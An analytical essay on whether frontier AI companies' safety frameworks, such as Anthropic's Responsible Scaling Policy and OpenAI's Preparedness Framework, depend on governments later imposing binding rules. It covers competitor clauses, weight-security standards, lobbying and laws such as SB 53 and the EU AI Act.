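# Should AI Labs' Safety Strategies Count on Governments Eventually Stepping In to Regulate?

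## What it means for a safety plan to count on regulation

A safety framework is an AI company's plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its own models. The companies that publish such plans build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). By March 2026, eleven other companies had adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

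The early frameworks were voluntary. Each company chose its own promises and largely judged for itself whether it had kept them. But several people who designed the frameworks expected governments to step in later, either by turning the plans into law or by providing protection that a single company cannot. A plan that relies on government action can fail even if the company does everything it can.

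### If-then commitments and the first RSP

The basic unit of a framework is the if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the company must have safeguard Y in place or delay the model. The level of ability that triggers the safeguard is called the capability threshold.

METR, a research organisation then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on its responsible scaling policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that could coach a novice through the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. The developer would need to be confident that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help from the model. It would also need security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that encode what the model can do. A thief with the weights can run the model cheaply and without the company's restrictions.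 RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and put the computing cost of running a frontier model at under half a cent for roughly 750 words.

If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it has to withhold the model, even from its own staff. Withholding the model does not prevent theft, though, because the weights already exist. If the developer cannot prevent theft, METR said, it should secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security is good enough.

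Anthropic (2023) turned this idea into a set of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because the model might offer some information relevant to weapons, but too unreliably to be of practical use. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model.

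Before training a model at that threshold, Anthropic had to make its security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights, and that states could do so only at significant expense. It could deploy the model only if world-class experts tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. To avoid crossing the threshold without noticing, the company promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It would pause if the models became too capable for the safeguards. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

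These were unilateral commitments, promises that a company makes whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 statement for the British government, described the protocols as unilateral. It also said that when the company judged how much danger a model added, it would not take into account what other companies' language models could already do, so it could not use those models as an excuse.

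Anthropic allowed one narrow exception. It could envisage loosening its restrictions, in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. METR had recommended a broader competitor clause, which lets a company loosen its safeguards depending on what rivals do. Under METR's version, a developer could carry on if others' scaling posed unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to admit openly that its own work was no longer safe and keep pressing governments for limits on everyone, itself included. METR's design therefore already relied on governments to stop a race that voluntary promises could not.

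Anthropic left the higher levels mostly undefined. It promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, and gave only a sketch in which stealing the weights would be prohibitively costly for a state, even with help from many employees and the model itself. Anthropic expected this to require new research and several years of planning. The sketch did not include help from governments.

### What the policy was for

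Anthropic (2026) restated the reasoning behind the policy in February 2026, when it replaced the RSP with a version that no longer promises a pause. It described four hopes, each of which depends more on the outside world than the one before.

Anthropic hoped its safety policy would put pressure on the company itself. If staff knew that a model could not launch without certain safeguards, they would build them faster. Anthropic also hoped that rivals would publish similar policies and compete to improve them, and that these might in time become industry standards or inform laws. The policy's thresholds were meant to produce shared evidence of danger. If Anthropic found that a model could support making a biological weapon from start to finish, it would apply its own safeguards and take the evidence to other companies and to governments, so that they would require the same. Some safeguards,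 such as protection against misuse by well-resourced states, were beyond any single company's reach. Anthropic hoped that by the time models called for these, the world would see the danger clearly and governments would help put them in place.

This account was written two and a half years after the event, and the documents from 2023 support some parts of it better than others. The wish for imitation appears in the statement for the British government, but the idea of governments stepping in to help at the highest levels is harder to find. METR did discuss abilities that would demand protection far beyond anything achievable at the time, but it suggested pausing indefinitely in that case until the science improved. Anthropic spelled out the link to legislation about a year after the first RSP, in *The case for targeted regulation*, which presents RSPs as a "prototype" for regulation and not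 a substitute. The company asked for laws that would make developers publish their plans, allow someone to verify them, and reward plans that work, though it was unsure what form the reward should take.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea, gives a similar explanation. He is one of the few people who can say what the designers intended, but he is far from neutral. He is married to Anthropic's president, declared in 2023 that the marriage gave him a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the 2026 version.

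Karnofsky lists three goals. One was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. The promises did not need to be unbreakable for this, since a company will go to some trouble to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own standard. Another was to create a testbed for regulation, because legislators would find it easier, both politically and in practice, to require a safeguard that many developers had already adopted. Karnofsky hoped that company practice would serve as a floor for the law if political will was strong, and he accepted that it might be the best available if political will was weak. The remaining goal was wider agreement about what the risks are and what would reduce them. METR used the word "testbed" in 2023, so at least that goal was not invented later.

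Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause, without regulation behind it, was never a core goal. This is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic published. The 2023 policy puts the commitment to pause in bold type, and the edition in force until the rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression this gave. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because the threat of a pause can motivate a company that never expects to carry it out. But if regulation doesn't arrive, such a company will continue without the safeguards it can't meet, whereas one that means its promise will stop. The first company's safety plan therefore depends on a law to require those safeguards.

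### Three ways of counting on the state

It helps to separate three things that a plan might expect from government.

A plan may aim to bring about a law. The company adopts a safeguard, shows that it is workable, and hopes legislators will require it of everyone. If they never do, the company misses that goal, but its own safeguards work as well as before.

A plan may need a law or other government action to work. Such a plan includes a safeguard that the company cannot provide alone, or cannot provide without losing ground to competitors that go without it. If the government does nothing, the company has to stop or proceed without the safeguard.

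A plan may also leave hard decisions to a later law, such as how much risk is acceptable, when a model is too dangerous to release, and who checks the developer's own answer. A company can leave the final say to legislators, but until they act, it decides by default. In *The case for targeted regulation*, Anthropic acknowledged that the public had no way to verify whether any developer was following its plan, and proposed that regulation should provide one.

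One plan can do all of these at once, as with protecting weights against the best-resourced states. RAND sorted defences into five security levels by the attackers they should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 3 should stop crime syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 5, or SL5, should defeat most top-priority operations by the most capable states. It requires keeping the weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, supervising everyone who enters the building, and maintaining eight independent layers of protection. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that achieving all of it would likely require help from the national security community. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the Level 3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder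 a determined great power.

Where a company needs the state is somewhat clearer than it was two years ago. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements that would let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A company can arrange many of these if it starts early enough, such as shielded buildings, networks with no outside connection, and chips that decrypt the weights only inside the processor. Vetting staff is harder. The draft includes a five-tier vetting scheme, which it describes as the closest a private employer can come to government security clearance. It leaves open whether that is close enough, or whether companies will need classified contracts, shared information or new legal authority.

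In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by other states as the most important priority. A company cannot provide that kind of deterrence. The paper also recommends that governments share classified intelligence about threats and invest in security that no firm could justify commercially. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both this paper and RAND's report, and Thiergart and colleagues thank two of the Irregular authors for their contributions, so the agreement between the three studies is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

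On this evidence, a company that promises SL5 probably needs the state's help with vetting, intelligence and perhaps deterrence, all of which a government could provide without regulating any AI company. The separate case for a rule that binds every developer is that isolated networks and restricted access slow research, so a developer that accepts them alone may fall behind one that does not. Anthropic conflated the two points in 2026 when it used RAND's finding to illustrate why its stricter safeguards might be impossible without collective action. That finding concerns help from security agencies and does not show that rivals must face the same requirements.

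A plan may also leave it to later law to decide which models' weights warrant this much protection. RAND deliberately did not say which models do, and Thiergart and colleagues let each developer designate the models that need SL5. Without a law that settles this, the company that would pay for the safeguard also decides whether a model needs it.

### The argument in three premises

The case for a plan that counts on regulation comes down to an argument with three premises.

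1. The costliest safeguards need a rule that also binds rivals. If only cautious developers slow down, incautious ones move ahead of them, and the overall danger may not fall and could even rise.

2. Company frameworks make such a rule likelier and better. They give legislators tested procedures to start from and experienced people to hire. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind RSPs, expected them to help in this way, and in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* he also held that voluntary action would not be enough. Critics in 2023 feared that the frameworks would take the place of stronger rules.

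3. Governments will adopt the rule early enough and make it strong enough. Early enough means before models reach the thresholds at which the costliest safeguards fall due. Strong enough means that the rule secures the safeguards themselves, and does not merely oblige companies to describe what they do.

If all three premises hold, a company can reasonably adopt the safeguards it can manage now and leave the most expensive ones to a rule that will take effect before they are needed. Not every plan needs all three. A plan that only tries to bring about a law depends mainly on the second premise, and its own safeguards remain in place if that premise is false. A plan that cannot work without a law, or that leaves its hardest decisions to the legislature, depends on the third premise as well.

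## How AI companies behave before regulation arrives

The argument's first premise is that the most burdensome safeguards need a rule that also binds rivals. Several companies include the same reasoning in their frameworks, as competitor clauses. These clauses differ in how easily a company can invoke them and how much it must admit when it does.

### Competitor clauses

METR attached demanding conditions to its 2023 version of the clause. A developer that invoked it would have to admit this to its employees, its board and state authorities, describe the danger as immediate, and acknowledge that its own models were among the causes. It would also have to keep testing for dangerous abilities, so it could not avoid the admission by stopping its tests.

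OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the "High" threshold, and during development too for one at the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI may lower the requirement in one area of risk if another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

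Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. One weakness is that OpenAI's minimum safeguards depend on the least careful serious rival. If that rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI needs very few to exceed them. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but it constrains OpenAI less once the rival's model is widely available, because a safeguard on OpenAI's model then prevents less harm. OpenAI also left out the parts of METR's version that involve governments, so it can use the clause without first lobbying for limits on everyone or saying that the situation has become dangerous.

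OpenAI also considers rivals' models in its ordinary decisions. When its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what comparable models elsewhere already make possible. The conditions on the competitor clause do not apply to that judgement. Anthropic told the British government in 2023 that it would not include other companies' models in the same calculation.

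In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, since they would protect society only if all relevant developers offered similar protection. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency, but Williams and Freund point out that the company widened it in October 2024. Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, it would also invest significantly in arguing for regulation to the US government. Anthropic put this in a footnote and the commitment to pause in the opening lines, which helps explain why many readers thought the commitment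 was unconditional.

### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. For these models, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security, comprehensive logs of its own AI development, and outside review of its published risk assessments. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry but does not promise to meet that standard alone. Under it, every developer of such models should make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most capable states and the developer's own chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

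The company's main reason is the one in premise 1. The company also says that a developer that pauses alone loses its ability to do safety research. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that models requiring protection against state-backed attackers would arrive within two years. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

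Karnofsky also thought the old policy was distorting the company's judgement. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to argue in writing that it had dealt with the most immediate risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 has neither that threshold nor that obligation. The episode fits Karnofsky's account, but it also means that Anthropic dropped a requirement shortly before it might have applied.

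Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It will also make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if it could adopt them at similar or lower cost, though not necessarily by delaying. None of these commitments covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, the case premise 1 describes.

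If Anthropic proceeds partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it must publish a comparison with them and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The decision also needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. These requirements include some of the disclosures METR proposed, but not METR's condition that a developer first exhaust the alternatives.

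Anthropic has since softened the impression that it would never pause on its own. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and described this as a clarification. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix does not require a pause. This commits the company only to considering a pause, so outsiders have little to hold it to.

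Version 3.0 also contains a less obvious argument for a binding rule. Under a credible industry-wide regime, developers would not have to worry about one another stealing their models' weights. They could then plan their security against fewer attackers, so a law requiring the safeguard might also make it cheaper.

### When a lone pause backfires

Premise 1 has to assume that if the leading lab pauses, the risk from its rivals rises by more than the pause removes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading lab adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and its only serious rival adds 3, about 5 in total. If the leader pauses, its 2 points disappear, but the rival may then speed up, cut corners or hire the leader's staff, and the risk it adds may grow. The pause backfires only if the rival's risk rises by more than 2 points, from 3 to above 5. If it rises by 1, the total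 still falls from 5 to 4.

The argument against pausing alone is therefore strongest for a leader that adds little risk itself. If the leader added only half a point, a slightly larger rise in the rival's risk would outweigh the benefit of pausing. A leader with dangerous models removes more risk by pausing. But pausing adds risk if the leader gives up safety research that would have made the rival's models safer. The argument doesn't justify omitting a safeguard that hardly slows the leader, because the rival would gain little from it.

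Nobody has measured how much more risk rivals would create if one company paused alone. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky says that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a lone pause as an opportunity, but he does not name them. His guess is reasonable, but it does not show that rivals would add more danger than the pause would remove.

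Critics of the rewrite object that a promise was never a commitment if the company could rewrite it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that rigid promises about a fast-changing field can force a company into measures that do little for safety. He prefers ambitious but achievable public goals that would embarrass a company if it missed them. This is a fair defence of flexible policies in general, but he largely concedes the objection, because a government that planned around the old promise would have relied on something Anthropic could withdraw.

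Some critics also argue that a company is cautious only if it acts cautiously, so a lab that matches its reckless rivals is reckless too, whatever its intentions. Karnofsky answers that dropping the promise does not commit Anthropic to proceed regardless of the risk, and that he would not want it to proceed if an industry-wide pause looked possible. He adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. That gives a cautious lab a reason to stay ahead, but only if it eventually proposes one.

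A pause by one lab might also change what governments do. Williams and Freund argue that a pause by Anthropic would have credibly shown that it took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. The invented example omits this effect, which could outweigh all the effects it includes. If the leader's pause led to a law that halved the risk from both labs, the total risk would fall from 5 to 2.5 even after the leader resumed.

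Karnofsky doubts that a pause would have this effect now. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, he said the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused on such ambiguous evidence would seem alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that a pause could become the right choice later. His reply is plausible, but it also weakens the third premise, since evidence too ambiguous to justify a pause may be too ambiguous to persuade a legislature to act.

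### Costly safeguards without a binding law

Companies have nevertheless taken on some burdensome safety work before any law required their rivals to do the same. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards against biological weapons involved much of the company, whose staff had to build classifiers into its products, keep them running cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and make sure partners selling the models applied the same rules. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something like the RSP, though he is unsure it was worth all the effort.

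Anthropic was less strict about theft of its model weights. In the month it activated the safeguards, it decided that its security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It reasoned that misuse was more likely to come from users getting around the restrictions than from stolen weights. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it took effect.

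In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering them unclear. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in force in April had no threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic went beyond what its policy required. It gave up about two months of general sales when it was probably ahead of its rivals, and a company in a closer race might have found that harder.

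OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that new monitoring would add about 20 per cent to computing costs, and that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for the release.

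These cases count against a broad version of premise 1, in which competition prevents companies from adopting any burdensome safeguard. Both companies accepted burdens that they could have avoided by citing competition from a rival. But a delay of two months, or a fifth more computing, is far less than the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared. The premise remains plausible for safeguards as demanding as that pause, and no company has tested it by adopting one.

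Anthropic's restraint has not satisfied its critics. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to the news site The Next Web, the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. They came from safety researchers and from accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The two groups presumably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead, so the number of signatures is weak evidence for any particular remedy.

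### What the companies ask of legislators

A company that believes only a binding rule can make the most expensive safeguards affordable should campaign for one. OpenAI initially took a similar position. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to withdraw licences from developers that broke safety standards.

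OpenAI later resisted several steps toward regulation. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, arguing that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. In March 2025 it asked the White House for preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws, and for a voluntary partnership between government and industry. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. A preference for federal rules explains the opposition to SB 1047, but not why Altman rejected prior approval in 2025 after asking for licences in 2023.

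In 2026 OpenAI's tone changed again. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices met new requirements in California and the European Union, and said that its internal practices went further than the law. In September, Axios reported, Altman backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slowdown. Later that month OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Requiring such documentation would demand much less of developers than the licence Altman proposed in 2023, and supporting a call for a slowdown is a smaller commitment than supporting a bill.

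Anthropic has been friendlier to regulation, but was slow to ask for the kind its own argument depends on. In July 2024 it asked California's legislators to amend SB 1047 so that the state could not punish developers before any harm had occurred, because it thought detailed rules were premature. Yet a rule enforced only after a catastrophe does little to stop a reckless rival from causing one. After the bill was amended, Amodei told the governor that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. In 2025 he argued publicly against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. That year Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, a California transparency law that requires companies to publish and follow a safety framework but does not specify the safeguards.

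Anthropic said it dropped the pause because of a lack of collective action. Williams and Freund replied that, by its own logic, the company should be pushing harder for regulation. They thought its efforts fell short, though they granted that the political climate was difficult. Other critics argued more sharply that political will depends partly on what the leading developers tell the public, so Anthropic could not treat its absence as something beyond the company's influence.

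Amodei's proposals of November 2026 largely answer this criticism. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but a government with these powers could stop Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic, which it cannot do under transparency laws. The proposals came nine months after Anthropic dropped its own commitment, so for most of 2026 the company had neither that commitment nor a comparable public plan to replace it with law.

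### The opposition and its money

Many investors don't believe such a rule would make anyone safer. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI but not regulate the development of models. It argues that startups and open-source developers cannot afford compliance work that a large company can easily absorb, that conflicting state laws make this worse, and that delay would help China. These problems are real, and they are worst when a law covers small developers as well as the few at the frontier. The firm also has a financial interest in light regulation because it has large holdings in AI companies.

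Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared the politics of AI to Prohibition in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. During Prohibition, sincere campaigners against alcohol helped bootleggers who profited from the ban. He argued that executives who call for AI regulation hope it will protect them from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. According to Axios, Sacks applied the same phrase to Amodei's plan in November 2026.

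People and companies in the AI industry are now funding opposing sides of the disagreement over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules over state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally. Brockman was helping to fund this campaign against stricter rules in the year before OpenAI's chief executive endorsed a slowdown. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards.

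Evidence that Anthropic would benefit from regulation fits both a sincere motive and a selfish one, since Premise 1 already implies that a careful company gains from a rule that binds careless ones. The design of the rule is a better test of the charge of capture. A licence with high fixed costs would shield large companies from startups, whereas Amodei's waiting period would fall mainly on the developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give those behind them time to catch up. In version 3.0 Anthropic also recommended sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. The power to block training is easier to abuse, because a large company with lawyers and government contacts is better placed than a newcomer to persuade officials that its training is safe.

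## Do company safety frameworks lead to laws?

Premise 2 is that company frameworks make a binding rule both more likely and better. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules built around frameworks since 2023, so there is now some evidence on both claims.

### The case in 2023

Paul Christiano thought company safety frameworks would give legislators tested procedures to start from and make it easier to argue that AI development needs serious precautions. He would have had significant reservations about frameworks if he had thought they made regulation harder. He said he was not a policy expert and was relying partly on the impressions of people with more experience. In most cases where he had seen frameworks proposed, the likely alternative was less action.

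In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the RSP, described how company commitments could become law. Companies would adopt if-then commitments, and governments would see the system in place and make it compulsory. In 2023 nobody knew how to show that a model capable of seizing control would not try to, so the early policies left that requirement unspecified. Once researchers learned to inspect what a model is doing internally, governments would add a compulsory test. A company that could not pass would have to stop, which would give it a reason to move staff from building larger models to understanding the ones it has.

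Hubinger had several reasons for starting with companies. If 80 per cent of an industry has accepted a safety standard and the rest has not, the obvious remedy is to make the rest comply, which governments are good at. Companies also give up future profits more readily than present ones, so they will accept strict conditions on models they haven't built yet. And anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies and governments to write that condition into a framework. Hubinger offered this as one way things might go well, not as a forecast. He was especially worried about whether governments would make the final test compulsory.

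### What the critics feared

Simeon Campos of SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, replied the same month with *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). In established risk management, a company sets a limit on tolerable risk, estimates its current risk, and reduces it below that limit. Anthropic's policy matched safeguards to capabilities without specifying how much risk would remain. Several experts had told Campos that models at ASL-3 might carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, which a legislator would not guess from the term "responsible scaling". Campos wanted companies to call the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead.

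He also doubted that a weak template would improve once it became law. In the discussion that followed, Campos argued that policymakers settle for a policy that looks good enough and seldom return to it. Europeans were still clicking through unpopular cookie banners seven years after the EU adopted its data protection law. Nuclear and aviation rules did become much stricter, but over decades and after accidents. Campos asked for an example of a safety framework that had changed fundamentally within five years without an accident prompting the change. Anthropic has since provided one by rewriting its policy within two and a half years, but it removed the promise to pause, which is hardly the kind of change its defenders had in mind.

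Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected to how much effort went into frameworks. Commenting on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalled that about three years earlier, people worried about AI had to choose between asking policymakers to slow AI directly, for instance by limiting the computing power used in training, and asking companies and governments for conditional promises. Habryka guessed that about 60 per cent of the field's talent and funding went into the conditional approach, much of it to organisations such as METR that test models for dangerous abilities.

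Karnofsky answered that the interest in testing was older than if-then commitments and that testing had other uses. Habryka conceded that he had overstated how much of Anthropic's safety work was due to the RSP, and lowered his estimate to 15 to 20 per cent. Even if his larger figure is right, it counts against premise 2 only if direct advocacy would have achieved more. Karnofsky said he had seen almost no interest among policymakers in limiting the size of training runs.

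### Self-regulation in other industries

Another worry is that voluntary plans reduce the pressure to pass laws. One commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, the company's 2023 announcement, wrote that self-regulation has often either prevented legislation or given the state a template to enforce. The commenter expected Anthropic's policy to hinder efforts to win an ambitious slowdown.

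Research on environmental policy gives this worry some support. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. If AI is similar, the spread of safety frameworks, which Hubinger hoped would prompt regulation, could also weaken demand for it. But the experiments measured what people wanted, and legislators also respond to lobbying, accidents and the news.

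Self-regulation can also give legislators a poor model to copy. The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, in the late 1980s. Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme had no effective penalties for members that fell short.

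Self-regulation worked better in the nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. It worked alongside an existing federal regulator that could shut a plant down. This is an encouraging precedent for combining self-regulation with law, but it doesn't show that self-regulation leads governments to create a regulator.

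### From SB 1047 to the Code of Practice

The first real test came in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, eleven months after the first RSP. The bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The bill also placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws by the American think tank CSIS.

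Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not treat voluntary frameworks as a substitute for law. His stated reasons therefore do not support the fear that frameworks reduce the pressure to legislate, though he may have had other reasons.

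Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, which shaped SB 53, the bill he signed a year later. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said it moved away from liability and towards transparency, and would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally enforceable. This is the clearest evidence for premise 2, because a legislator describes turning company promises into law.

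SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework, follow it, and report on their risk assessments before deploying a powerful new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic noted in its endorsement. Legislators removed outside audits from an earlier draft in September 2025 after technology companies called them too burdensome, according to AINews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*.

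New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest provision in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and amend the bill along the lines of SB 53. The law keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It cannot be enforced until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

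The European Union went further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still satisfy the Act. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

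| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Full text to the regulator; public summary where needed |
| Follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for signatories |
| Stop if risk is unacceptable | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No | No | Yes, for signatories, by criteria they set |
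| Outside audit | Every year | No | No | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Official power to block | Through a court order | None before release | None before release | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
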